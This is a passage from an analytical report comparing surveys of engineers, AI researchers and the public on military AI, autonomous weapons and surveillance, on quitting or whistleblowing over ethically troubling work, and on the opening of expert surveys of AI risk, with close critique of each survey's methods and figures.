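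CSET compared its survey with RAND's and concluded that both found most tech professionals "comfortable and willing to work on DOD projects". This goes further than the data. Only 38 percent of CSET's respondents felt positive about such work in general, and the higher figure of 64 percent, from the experiment, depends on the mix of contracts. According to RAND's listing for its report, one aim was to learn about engineers' willingness to contribute, but the results that CSET compares are about comfort, and engineers may be comfortable with a use without being willing to work on it.

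### Comfort, willingness and behaviour

Few people think it wrong for the Pentagon to check its accounts with AI, but that doesn't mean they want to work on it. RAND's respondents were overwhelmingly comfortable with AI that audits financial transactions. In CSET's survey, respondents asked whether they would work on AI for DoD's back office were less willing than those asked about predicting storms.

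Low pay, or the practical obstacles that CSET's respondents named, can also deter someone who is comfortable with a project. Some people can't easily take part because security clearances generally require US citizenship. About a fifth of the CSET respondents who reported their citizenship were not US citizens. Conversely, an engineer who is uneasy about a targeting system may work on it because he needs the salary or thinks he can make it safer than his replacement would.

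CSET was therefore right to warn that comfort is only one of the things that decide what people work on, but it misdescribed how its survey differed from RAND's. It wrote that RAND had measured "attitude or belief", whereas CSET's own respondents, who were asked about their willingness to work on projects, "were assessed on behavior". But CSET's main question, as Aiken and colleagues printed it, asked how people "generally feel" about working on a DoD-funded project. This measures an attitude toward one's own work, which is closer to behaviour than an attitude toward somebody else's use of AI.

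The experiment came closer to measuring behaviour, but it recorded only stated intentions. Elsewhere in the survey, CSET asked about past work, and about a quarter of respondents said they had worked directly on a DoD-funded project. That figure depends on respondents' memory and on their knowing who funded the project.

In the survey, 64 percent of engineers said they would be willing to join hypothetical military projects. The figure does not show how many would join a real project if offered one, so an employer or military planner cannot base staffing plans on it.

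### Evidence since 2021

RAND finished collecting answers ten months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons was still in force. The war may have made defense work more appealing to some engineers, and the use of AI in real conflicts may have put others off, so the 2021 figures are best read as a record of opinion before these events.

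In later research, Bowne interviewed representatives of commercial AI firms, and none of them called ethical concerns about DoD's use of AI an absolute "deal breaker" for their firm. Most placed the ethics of military AI on a spectrum from commercial uses to lethal ones, and several thought that keeping a human in control could make uses near the lethal end more acceptable. The majority, at both large companies and start-ups, would be comfortable with a contract that could have lethal effects. Several people from start-ups said that their firms would not supply technology for lethal use even under human control. Those firms could still sell DoD other things, which is presumably why their representatives did not see ethics as a reason to avoid the department altogether.

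These interviews fit RAND's results in that lethal uses divided opinion and human control mattered. But they record what companies would sell, and managers who would sign a contract don't necessarily speak for the engineers who would carry it out. One interviewee also used a criterion outside RAND's three factors, saying the firm would probably stop when asked to build "things of a uniquely military capability". By this standard, a general-purpose model that an army uses for targeting could be acceptable, while a less dangerous product made only for soldiers might not be. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons depends instead on how the customer uses the model.

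## Autonomous weapons: the views of AI researchers and of the public

RAND's respondents rated how comfortable they were with lethal AI. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues had earlier surveyed machine learning (ML) researchers on what they would do if their own organization decided to research autonomous weapons (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

They ran the survey between 16 September and 13 October 2019, about six months before CSET's. They emailed 3,030 researchers who had had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences, and offered a one-in-ten chance of a $250 gift card. Of these, 524 (17 percent) completed at least part of the survey. Eighty percent of respondents worked in academia, which CSET's survey left out, and 35 percent in industry, with some in both. A third were still studying for a doctorate. Just over half worked in North America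 and a third in Europe. The questionnaire also covered trust in institutions, publication norms and AI safety research, which 68 percent thought should have a higher priority.

### Researchers on three kinds of military work

Zhang and colleagues asked whether respondents supported or opposed researchers in their own country working on three kinds of technology. Each respondent saw two of the three, in random order:

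- lethal autonomous weapons for the country's military
- surveillance technology for its intelligence agencies, to help them analyze images, video, sound and text
- logistics algorithms for its military, to improve how it buys, stores and moves supplies such as weapons and food

Answers ran from -2 ("strongly oppose") through 0 ("neither support nor oppose") to +2 ("strongly support").

| Kind of work | Mean | Strongly oppose | Somewhat oppose | Neither | Support | People asked |
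|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | -1.3 | 58% | 16% | 14% | 7% | 306 |
| Surveillance | -0.3 | 20% | 21% | 26% | 28% | 289 |
| Logistics | 0.5 | 6% | 8% | 36% | 44% | 281 |

The remaining 5 or 6 percent in each row did not know or did not answer. The mean for autonomous weapons is the sum of all the scores divided by the number of people who gave an opinion, 292. The 178 people who strongly opposed the work contribute -356, the 48 who somewhat opposed it contribute -48, and the 22 supporters contribute +24. The sum is -380, so the mean is -1.3, which is between "somewhat" and "strongly" opposed.

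About 41 percent of researchers opposed surveillance work, 28 percent supported it, and only about a quarter were neutral. The mean is close to zero because the opposing and supporting answers largely cancel out.

Few researchers objected to military work as such. Only 14 percent opposed work on the logistics algorithms, even though respondents were told that these could help to move weapons. Because researchers were assigned questions at random, the groups should have similar views, so at least six in ten researchers probably opposed work on autonomous weapons but not work on logistics. RAND found the same pattern among software engineers, 71 percent of whom were uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force. The closeness of that figure to the 74 percent of researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons is partly coincidence, since being uncomfortable with a weapon is different from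 opposing colleagues' work on it.

Answers to the surveillance question are poor evidence of what researchers think of the uses that Anthropic later refused to allow, because the question was about intelligence agencies analyzing more data and did not mention mass surveillance of a country's own citizens. A respondent could easily have pictured satellite photographs of a foreign airfield.

### What opponents said they would do

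Zhang and colleagues asked only the people who opposed a kind of work what they would do if their organization decided to research that technology. These people chose from a list any actions they would take.

| Action | Opponents of autonomous weapons (225) | Everyone asked about autonomous weapons (306) | Opponents of surveillance (115) | Opponents of logistics (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 75% | 55% | 74% | 72% |
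| Raise concerns with a superior | 69% | 51% | 72% | 62% |
| Sign a petition | 61% | 45% | 62% | 52% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 42% | 31% | 27% | 18% |
| Join a public protest | 40% | 29% | 34% | 22% |
| Speak out publicly | 34% | 25% | 36% | 22% |
| Speak out anonymously | 34% | 25% | 33% | 25% |

People who cite this survey may report that 42 percent of researchers would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons, or that 31 percent would. Both numbers come from the same answers, but the first is a share of opponents and the second is a share of everyone asked. Of the 306 people asked about autonomous weapons, 225 (73.5 percent) opposed the work and answered the follow-up. Forty-two percent of those 225 is about 95 people, or 31 percent of the 306. Likewise, the 34 percent of opponents who would speak out publicly are 25 percent of everyone asked.

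The lower figure is more useful to an employer estimating how many of its researchers might leave, because it is a share of everyone who saw the question, not just the opponents. It assumes that nobody who was neutral or in favour would resign, which seems safe. Only 306 of the 524 respondents saw the question, and the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

Opponents of each of the three kinds of work were about equally likely to say they would avoid the project, but 42 percent of those who opposed work on autonomous weapons would resign or threaten to, compared with 27 percent for surveillance and 18 percent for logistics. This is probably because nearly 80 percent of those who opposed autonomous weapons work did so strongly, compared with about half of those who opposed surveillance work. Avoiding a project usually takes little sacrifice, so a mild objection may be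 enough, whereas leaving a job takes a strong one. Among everyone asked, 11 percent would resign or threaten to over surveillance and 2 percent over logistics.

When Aiken and colleagues adapted this question for a CSET survey, resigning was one of the least common choices. The two results are compatible because the CSET survey also asked people who liked the project, and none of its contracts involved autonomous weapons.

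Because "resign or threaten to resign" was a single option, the survey can't show how many of the 31 percent would actually leave and how many would only threaten to in the hope of changing the decision. Resigning also has different consequences for a doctoral student than for an engineer with a mortgage. And most respondents worked in academia, where many must have thought it unlikely that their university would ever start to develop such weapons. It is easier to promise to resign over something that will probably never happen, and these researchers might not keep the promise if it did.

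### Google's withdrawal from Project Maven

Zhang and colleagues also described Project Maven to the AI researchers in three sentences and asked whether they supported Google's decision not to renew its contract for the project. Thirty-eight percent strongly supported the decision, 21 percent somewhat supported it, 9 percent opposed it, and 23 percent took no side.

About six in ten respondents agreed with the protesters at Google about the outcome. The question's wording may have led some of them to that answer, since it included the ethical concerns of Google's employees but no argument for keeping the contract. Respondents were also answering a year after the event, when supporting the decision required no sacrifice from them.

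Researchers who opposed work on autonomous weapons were more likely to support Google's withdrawal. On the same five-point scale, average support was almost a point higher among those who strongly opposed such work than among those who were neutral. Maven's software did not fire at anything, but some researchers may have seen it as a step toward weapons that do. Others may have disliked both Maven and autonomous weapons work because they distrusted the military.

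### Trust in the military

US-based AI researchers tended to distrust the US military, and trusted it less than the public did. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they would trust various organizations to act in the best interests of the public if those organizations could strongly shape the development of advanced AI. On a scale from 0 ("no trust at all") to 3 ("a great deal of trust"), researchers based in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, below the 1 that stood for "not too much trust". In a 2018 survey of 2,000 US adults, the public gave it 1.56, a score that only university researchers matched.

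Only 56 US-based researchers rated the military, because each respondent saw just a few of the organizations. The size of the gap is therefore somewhat uncertain, but allowing for sampling error alone, it is unlikely to be less than 0.6 points.

The questions also differed. The researchers rated their trust in an organization that could "strongly shape" AI, while the public rated its confidence in the military to "develop" it. Other results from the public survey suggest that this difference in wording matters little. For several organizations, including Google and Microsoft, some respondents answered a question about developing AI and others answered one about managing its development and use. Each organization's average differed by at most 0.16 points between the two versions, and the gap over the military is about five times as large.

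US-based researchers trusted their government about as much as the American public did, with average ratings of 1.11 and 1.05. But the public trusted the military considerably more than the government, while US-based researchers trusted the government more. Researchers outside the United States also trusted the government of the country where they worked more than its military (1.33 versus 0.83).

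Aiken and colleagues found a similar pattern among 75 AI professionals in 2020. The professionals had less trust in the US military to develop AI in the public interest, and slightly more trust in the US government, than the public did in the same 2018 survey. Their sample came from companies, while Zhang and colleagues' came mostly from universities, so the low trust in the military can't be just an academic attitude. Both surveys had many nonrespondents, but this would explain the result only if respondents were unusually hostile to the military and not to the government.

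### How firm is public opposition?

Americans can trust their military and still oppose giving it autonomous weapons. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed Americans in 2013, after the campaign group Human Rights Watch had claimed that the idea of "killer robots" caused widespread revulsion. Carpenter's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016) reports that a majority opposed such weapons and that people who were unsure leaned toward caution. Military personnel, veterans and their families opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public, and active-duty troops most of all, according to Carpenter's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013). People who serve in the armed forces presumably do not distrust them, so they may have opposed the weapons because they doubted that the machines would work or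 felt that killing should remain a human responsibility.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked with Zhang on the survey of researchers, used a survey experiment to test how firm this opposition was (Horowitz 2016, *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*). Some Americans gave their opinion without any context, while others first read about a particular situation, such as one in which autonomous weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect US troops. Without context, most people were again opposed. Support rose significantly when the description made the weapons seem more necessary.

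Supporters of a ban had argued that public opposition showed that autonomous weapons violate the Martens Clause. Under this provision in the laws of war, people remain protected by the "dictates of public conscience" even where no treaty covers a weapon. Horowitz concluded from the experiment that it was too early to claim a violation, because opinion could still change.

Carpenter objected that the scenarios were all favourable to the weapons and that an experiment of this kind was the wrong way to measure the public's conscience. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that the scenarios were deliberately favourable. Earlier research had shown that people opposed the weapons, so the aim was to see whether good arguments could reduce that opposition. If the arguments had failed, that would have been strong evidence of a firm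 moral objection. Horowitz also expected opposition to increase if a scenario showed the weapons performing worse than other weapons, but had not tested this.

Both have a point. The experiment showed that many people will change their answer when given a military reason to, but it could not show where opinion would settle after a public debate with arguments on both sides. The participants were also a convenience sample, people who were easy to recruit and did not necessarily represent the country. The share of supporters in each group is therefore unreliable, but the differences between the groups are more trustworthy because participants were randomly assigned what to read.

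Horowitz noted that most people know little about autonomous weapons, so they may form some of their opinions on the spot when surveyed. People who work in AI are less likely to do this. Aiken and colleagues found that AI professionals were more familiar with the international debate on autonomous weapons than with DoD's AI projects. Researchers who have heard the arguments may be harder to sway, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They defined the weapons neutrally and gave no arguments for or against them, so their result is best compared with the answers that Carpenter and Horowitz got from people who had not read a scenario.

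Other countries' behaviour may be an especially persuasive argument for autonomous weapons. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as telling an audience that the public's moral qualms disappear when adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. In CSET's survey, by contrast, a growing foreign threat would have swayed few of the AI professionals who felt negative about DoD work. However, members of the public were judging a weapon that somebody else would build, not work they would do themselves.

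### US polls during the Anthropic dispute

For years, pollsters had to describe autonomous weapons to people who had mostly never thought about them. Anthropic's dispute with DoD in early 2026 put the subject in the news. On 25 February, the day before Anthropic refused DoD's terms, Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 US adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026).

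Seventy-nine percent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75 percent said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. When Morning Consult asked what the United States should do about AI-controlled weapons, 49 percent said it should research but not deploy them, 21 percent said it should develop and deploy them, and 13 percent opposed even research.

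These answers are compatible with a good deal of military AI. Seventy-one percent agreed that the country should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand them and to defend against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. The statement included two reasons to agree and none to disagree, so the figure is probably too high. But most people seem to accept some work on these weapons as a precaution.

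Morning Consult also found that 53 percent of respondents said AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, including by banning its use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Another 29 percent said companies should have to give the military full access.

Two weeks later, from 8 to 12 March, the polling company Change Research asked 1,541 registered voters what should happen if a company did not want the military to use its software for certain purposes. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), 42 percent said the company should decide, and 17 percent said the military should be able to use the technology anyway. Both figures are lower than Morning Consult's, but this may reflect differences between the polls rather than a change in opinion. Change Research offered a third option, a compromise between the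 two sides, which 23 percent chose. It also polled only registered voters, while Morning Consult polled adults in general.

Party loyalty mattered much more on some questions than on others. In Morning Consult's poll, 81 percent of both Democrats and Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision on lethal force. When Change Research described the dispute between Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, 78 percent of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 4 percent with Hegseth, while 62 percent of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 14 percent with Anthropic. Anthropic led 47 percent to 31 percent overall, and 44 percent to 35 percent among voters from military families.

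The share of Americans who sided with Anthropic does not measure opposition to autonomous weapons, because the dispute was also about who sets the rules. Republicans who want a human to control lethal force could still side with Hegseth. Some of Donald Trump's voters told Change Research that a company that takes the government's money should not dictate how the government uses its product. Also, in late February, 56 percent of adults had heard "not much" or nothing at all about the dispute.

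When Morning Consult asked respondents whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 14 percent chose the military, the same share as chose AI companies, while 22 percent chose an independent scientific or ethics board. These figures do not show that trust in the military has fallen sharply since 2018, because the earlier survey asked people to rate each institution separately. Someone who trusts the military a fair amount may still trust a scientific board more.

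### Public opinion in nine countries

Survey results from other countries are more mixed than those from the US polls. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

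Three of the uses were nonlethal: analyzing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and running a defense system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

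In every country, people found the non-lethal uses more appropriate on average than the lethal ones, and the fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six. Yet its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. In the other eight countries, including the United States, it was 4 or higher. (Jungherr and colleagues mistakenly give the midpoint as 3.5 in one passage.)

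Differences in wording probably explain much of the apparent conflict between this result and the 79 percent of Americans who said a month later that a human should always make the final decision. Jungherr and colleagues described a defense system that destroys "enemy units", which may bring to mind something that shoots down incoming drones, and nothing in the description suggests that civilians might be nearby. Morning Consult asked about a general principle, and people often accept exceptions to principles they support. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that their example was defensive, while the ethical debate centres on offensive weapons.

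Jungherr and colleagues also found that support for military AI was most strongly associated with people's opinion of AI in general. On seven-point scales, someone who rated the benefits of AI to society one point higher was on average 0.45 points more supportive of its military uses. Approval of military force had the next strongest association, with a difference of 0.17 points. People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were no less supportive of the six uses overall, but they were clearly less supportive of the fully autonomous system.

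If the same were true of ML researchers, they might be expected to accept military AI readily, since they have chosen careers in AI. But most of them opposed work on autonomous weapons. They may know more about how such systems fail, or their distrust of the military may outweigh their enthusiasm for AI. The surveys can't settle this, because Jungherr and colleagues did not single out AI specialists and Zhang and colleagues did not report how beneficial their respondents thought AI was.

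### Where researchers and the public differ

The size of the gap between AI researchers and the public depends on which members of the public are counted as opponents. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about the "development" of autonomous weapons "to be used by the military", and 74 percent opposed such work. In Morning Consult's poll, 62 percent of the public either wanted research without deployment or opposed research altogether. If all of them would have opposed the work that Zhang and colleagues described, the gap is 12 percentage points. If only the 13 percent who opposed all research would have done so, it is 61 points.

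The first reading seems closer to the original question, but even then the samples differ. The researchers answered in 2019, before the war in Ukraine made armed drones familiar, and nearly half of them worked outside North America. They are also far better educated than the average citizen. In Carpenter's survey, Americans with more education were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, so a 12-point gap might reflect education more than knowledge of AI.

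One question went to both researchers and the public in nearly the same form, and the two groups gave similar answers. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how important it was, on a scale from 0 to 3, for technology companies and governments to manage various problems over the next ten years, and compared the answers with those from the 2018 survey of the public. One item was developing treaties to prevent the misuse of lethal autonomous weapons. Researchers rated it 2.47 on average and the public rated it 2.58, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

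Researchers and the public were much further apart on reducing the risks of competition between the United States and China over AI, which researchers rated 1.77 and the public 2.52. Even researchers with a first degree from a US university rated it only 1.90. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their survey's wording may explain the researchers' low ratings, since a researcher could believe that the competition is dangerous but doubt that companies and governments can do much about it.

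The difference in trust is better supported. In two surveys, people who work in AI trusted the US military less than the public did, but neither survey found that they trusted the US government less. The difference over the military could matter even where researchers and the public want the same rules. Most Americans want a human to make the final decision on lethal force, and in practice that human would usually belong to the military. A promise from DoD to keep its officers in control may therefore reassure much of the public but do less to persuade the researchers whose help DoD needs.

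## Tech workers on ethically troubling work and leaving over it

Most of the surveys described so far asked people to predict their reaction to a hypothetical project. In early 2019 Doteveryone, a British think tank that campaigned for responsible technology, asked tech workers about decisions they had already witnessed. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reports the results.

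The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 UK tech workers online between 25 February and 6 March, using the government's definition of digital, data and technology roles, which covers designers and product managers as well as engineers. Twenty-eight percent said they had seen somebody at work choose how to design, build or market a technology in a way they thought "could have negative consequences for people or society".

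That standard is easy to meet, since the harm only had to be possible. Respondents' examples included products sold without proper testing, addictive features, "too much monitoring and spying on people", and automation that would eliminate jobs.

Of the 287 people who had seen such a decision, 51 percent said they raised it with colleagues, 47 percent raised it with a manager or HR, 29 percent reported it to an outside body, 18 percent left the company, and 10 percent did nothing. Respondents could give more than one answer.

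### How many workers left

The 18 percent who left their jobs over a harmful decision are a share of those who had seen one. Of all 1,010 respondents, 53 had left for this reason, or 5 percent. Packt Hub, a site for software developers, wrongly reported that 18 percent of all respondents had left their jobs over ethics, which would be about 180 people.

| Group | Saw a decision they thought harmful | Left, as a share of those who saw one | Left, as a share of the whole group |
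|---|---|---|---|
| All tech workers | 28% | 18% | 5% |
| Workers in AI | 59% | 27% | 16% |
| Senior managers and executives | 47% | 26% | 12% |

People in AI were about three times as likely as tech workers in general to have left a job over a harmful decision, mostly because they were twice as likely to have seen one. Among those who had seen such a decision, people in AI were also one and a half times as likely to leave.

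Miller and Coldicutt called this "a cause of particular concern", but they did not say how many of the 1,010 respondents worked in AI. If, hypothetically, a tenth of them did, the 16 percent would be about 16 people, and a few different answers would change it noticeably. They also wrote that 59 percent of AI workers had worked on products they thought might be harmful, but the question was about decisions made at work, which could have concerned another team's product.

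The question had no time limit, so these figures are not annual rates. Someone with twenty years in the industry had far more chances to see a bad decision, and to leave over one, than someone in a first job. This probably explains part of the high figure for senior managers.

### Leavers and stayers

Of those who saw a harmful decision, 18 percent left and 10 percent did nothing, so roughly seven in ten took some action and stayed. Many of them may have got what they wanted, since 79 percent of people who reported a concern, inside or outside the company, said it was resolved satisfactorily.

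The AI workers' answers are harder to reconcile. Ninety-three percent of those who reported a concern said it was resolved, yet 27 percent of those who had seen a harmful decision quit. Some may have quit without reporting anything, or quit even though they were satisfied with the response. The question covered all such occasions together, so some may also have had two experiences, one that ended well and one that led them to quit.

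Of the 53 people in the Doteveryone survey who had left a job over ethically troubling work, 30 percent named revenue and growth targets as the greatest barrier to thinking about a product's consequences, compared with 15 percent of tech workers overall. They may have worked for companies that put more emphasis on revenue, or they may have faced the same pressure as everyone else and minded it more.

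Answers from workers who left don't show what their former colleagues thought. A colleague who stayed might have considered the product harmless, agreed that it was harmful but needed the salary, or hoped to fix it. To find out, researchers would have to question people who left and people who stayed at the same company about the same decision, which Doteveryone's survey was not designed to do.

The count of leavers also has gaps. Ipsos MORI surveyed people who work in technology, so it missed anyone who had left the industry. It also did not count people who turned down a job offer on ethical grounds. Both omissions make 5 percent too low as a measure of how many people avoid work they object to. But people often have several reasons for changing jobs and may prefer to remember the principled one, which could inflate the figure.

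Collections of well-known cases are even more selective. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin-based nonprofit that supports AI company staff who want to raise concerns, has published accounts of six named people who spoke up at technology companies and 16 anonymous disclosures to journalists. AIWI reports that all six named people tried internal channels first and that the companies later made some kind of change. But AIWI chose the 22 cases from more than 70 and relied on public sources. The collection would not include someone who complained to a manager, got nowhere and kept quiet, so it can't show how often speaking up works.

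### What developers say they would do

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, added ethics questions to its annual survey in January 2018. Over 100,000 developers took the survey, according to Stack Overflow's *2018 developer survey results live* (2018). Packt Hub reported that 58.5 percent said they would not write code for an unethical purpose, 4.8 percent said they would and 35.6 percent said it depended on what it was. Computer Weekly combined the last two groups and wrote that around 40 percent would consider writing such code in certain circumstances.

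The sample is very large, but the respondents chose to spend half an hour on a website's questionnaire, and adding more such people would not make it more representative. The word "unethical" is a bigger problem. Each respondent had to supply an example, so the 58.5 percent would refuse work that they themselves consider wrong. We can't tell whether they would consider a Pentagon contract unethical.

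According to Fudzilla's *Developers leave moral choices to management*, 58 percent of respondents held upper management responsible for unethical code, 23 percent the person who had the idea, and 20 percent the developer who wrote it. Only 13 percent would report unethical code publicly, according to HackerNoon's *The biggest takeaways from StackOverflow’s Developer Survey 2018*.

A more specific question produced far fewer refusals. *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) uses a smartphone survey of 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley, which the research firm RIWI conducted in mid-2024. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Miklian and Hoelscher then asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict "certain human freedoms or liberties", such as by building a security feature that could be used to surveil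 citizens. Seventy-four percent said they would still build it, and 26 percent said they would refuse or take the matter to someone more senior.

The two samples differ, but the wording probably accounts for much of the gap. A developer who reads "unethical purpose" may think of something monstrous, while a security feature that somebody might misuse is an ordinary product. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) said that most engineers "would turn a blind eye". That phrase implies that they saw something wrong with the feature, and some presumably didn't. The 74 percent also seems to include people who would protest first and then do the work, because one answer option was to do it "without significant objection". Over half of respondents at social media and advertising technology firms chose that option.

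Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that developers comply because of pressure at work, a sense of duty, or the belief that someone else would build the feature anyway. These explanations are plausible, but their questions did not test them. They also conclude that refusing tasks and whistleblowing are rare, although they asked about a hypothetical case. Doteveryone's respondents described real cases and usually did something about them, but mostly they talked to somebody, which is much easier than refusing.

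### Quick polls on military and police work

BuzzFeed News and the survey company Lucid surveyed 1,000 tech professionals between 27 December 2018 and 10 January 2019, a few months after Google decided to drop Project Maven. Fifty-nine percent agreed that "tech companies should work with the US government on military projects". In a separate poll of American consumers, 38 percent agreed.

The figure is often cited as evidence that most tech workers never shared the protesters' views. It may be right, but BuzzFeed published only a few sentences on its methods. It describes the sample as representative of professionals aged 18 to 64 who worked more than 30 hours a week for a tech company with at least 500 employees. BuzzFeed does not explain how Lucid found them or what counts as a tech professional, so the sample could include accountants and sales staff. The reported margin of error of three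 points is what a probability sample of the same size would have, but BuzzFeed never says that it used one. The consumers were polled by a different company, so part of the 21-point gap may come from how the two companies recruit people.

Answers about the media show why agree-or-disagree questions call for caution. Fifty-two percent agreed that tech employees should speak freely with the media, and 49 percent agreed that they should not share information with it, so at least a few people must have agreed with both. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown, which may have inflated support for the only statement about military work that the article reports, a favourable one. That statement also measures approval of what companies do, whereas CSET asked AI professionals about doing such work themselves, and 38 percent felt positive.

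Blind, an app where employees discuss their companies anonymously, asked its users two questions about AI for law enforcement. About 43 percent of the IBM employees who answered and 37 percent of those at Apple said they would build it, according to FedScoop's *Many workers at AI companies have reservations about law enforcement use*. Roughly seven in ten employees of the companies covered were worried about the misuse of AI, so many of those willing to do the work may have been worried too.

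Such a poll reaches only employees who use the app and choose to answer. They may be unhappier with their employers than their colleagues are, or more talkative, and nobody can correct for this without knowing who they are. But because the poll is anonymous, respondents have less reason to give the answer their employer would like.

### Engineers who had ethical concerns

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, sought people with relevant experiences rather than a representative sample. From May to August 2022 they advertised on Twitter, programming forums, Stack Overflow's blog and channels devoted to software ethics, and in person at a developer meetup. They asked whether people had ever had ethical concerns about a software system they had been asked to work on, and let respondents decide what counted as ethical. They received 115 responses and interviewed 21 respondents,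 for 41 minutes on average.

Military uses were the most common concern, raised by 17 people, followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Five of the 17 had worked on software that lets drones navigate by themselves. Others were uneasy about training simulations, military logistics, or a tool that finds faults in jet engines. Some engineers, then, object to work far from the battlefield, including logistics, which RAND's respondents overwhelmingly accepted. Widder and colleagues stress that these numbers don't show how common such worries are among engineers, because people without concerns had little reason to respond.

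Interviewees also described resisting in ways that lists of survey options tend to miss. One engineer, told to build a way around spam filters, deliberately wrote a bad one. Another, worried about software that identifies people from their faces, argued that the team was short of staff and so persuaded managers to settle for software that checks whether two pictures show the same person. A third refused to release a rushed update to hospital software and dared the manager to fire him, and the company reconsidered.

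People usually resigned only after other steps had failed, and the results varied. One person had refused a contract, saw the company hire somebody else, and wondered whether it would have been more ethical to accept the work and do it badly. Another heard that the client had canceled the project after he quit. Several avoided the problem earlier by ignoring job advertisements or dropping out of interviews. An engineer who wanted to leave defense work thought he might have to move to another state because so many local employers had military contracts.

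### What stopped people from acting

Money was the most obvious obstacle. Respondents to Widder and colleagues mentioned high prices and families to support. Those who did act often had savings, few debts or parents who could help. One could afford to leave because of a life insurance payment after his father's death. Immigrants on H-1B skilled-worker visas had even less freedom, because if they quit, they have to find another employer quickly or leave the United States.

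Some interviewees feared for their reputation. After one raised a concern in the aid sector, a director told them that the sector was small and that their career there was more or less over. People were reluctant to speak up to hostile managers, but also to likeable ones, because it felt unkind to accuse a friendly boss of something unethical. One interviewee found it easier to object when working from home, at a distance from the manager.

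The scope of the objection also mattered. A company will often fix a bug that makes a crane simulation unsafe, because it wants the simulation to work. But an engineer at a payday lender objected to the whole business, and he saw no point in asking the founders to close it. Engineers who object to all weapons are in the same position at a weapons company and can do little except leave.

Staff at frontier labs are better paid and can find new jobs more easily than most of these engineers, but many report that they don't know how to raise a concern. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described early results from an anonymous survey of these insiders in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Fifty-five percent of respondents did not know about the whistleblowing policy their company claimed to have. More than 90 percent could not name an organisation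 that supports whistleblowers, and about half had little confidence that they could judge whether a risk was serious. None was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

Koch gave no sample size. AIWI distributed the survey through its own network and then through a public call, so it may have attracted people who already had concerns. AIWI also has an interest in these findings, because it campaigns for companies to publish their policies and offers the kind of support that respondents had not heard of. But people interested in whistleblowing should know more about it than their colleagues, so ignorance of the policies could be even more widespread than it was among respondents.

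The companies describe their arrangements more favourably. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four of them said their policies explicitly protect employees who report a concern in good faith. OpenAI's published *Raising Concerns Policy* forbids retaliation. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend OpenAI in any dispute that followed. Most staff can also be dismissed without cause, and could then lose valuable future payouts.

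Some insiders don't trust the channels they know about. In AIWI's *AI Companies*, one expects using them to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal, and another finds it uncomfortable even to ask how they work. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on whistleblowing, which would give employees a reason to avoid learning the procedure.

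The same fear makes these people hard to survey. AIWI has designed a newer questionnaire with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI checks that they are genuine by controlling how the links circulate and asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It promises to collect no metadata, but elsewhere on the same page it says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors. This contradiction might well deter employees who worry about being identified.

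## Surveys of AI researchers on extinction and other catastrophic risk

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. It asks people who publish at leading AI venues when machines will match human abilities, and how good or bad the consequences will be. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

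In 2016 and 2022 Grace invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences from which Zhang and colleagues drew their 2019 sample. About 17 percent of those invited in 2022 responded, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 wave, which added four venues. The researchers had working email addresses for 18,459 people who had published at one of the six venues in the previous year, and 15 percent responded. They offered everyone $50 because this had substantially raised the response rate in a pilot. Respondents from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the rest, so the results can still be compared with earlier waves.

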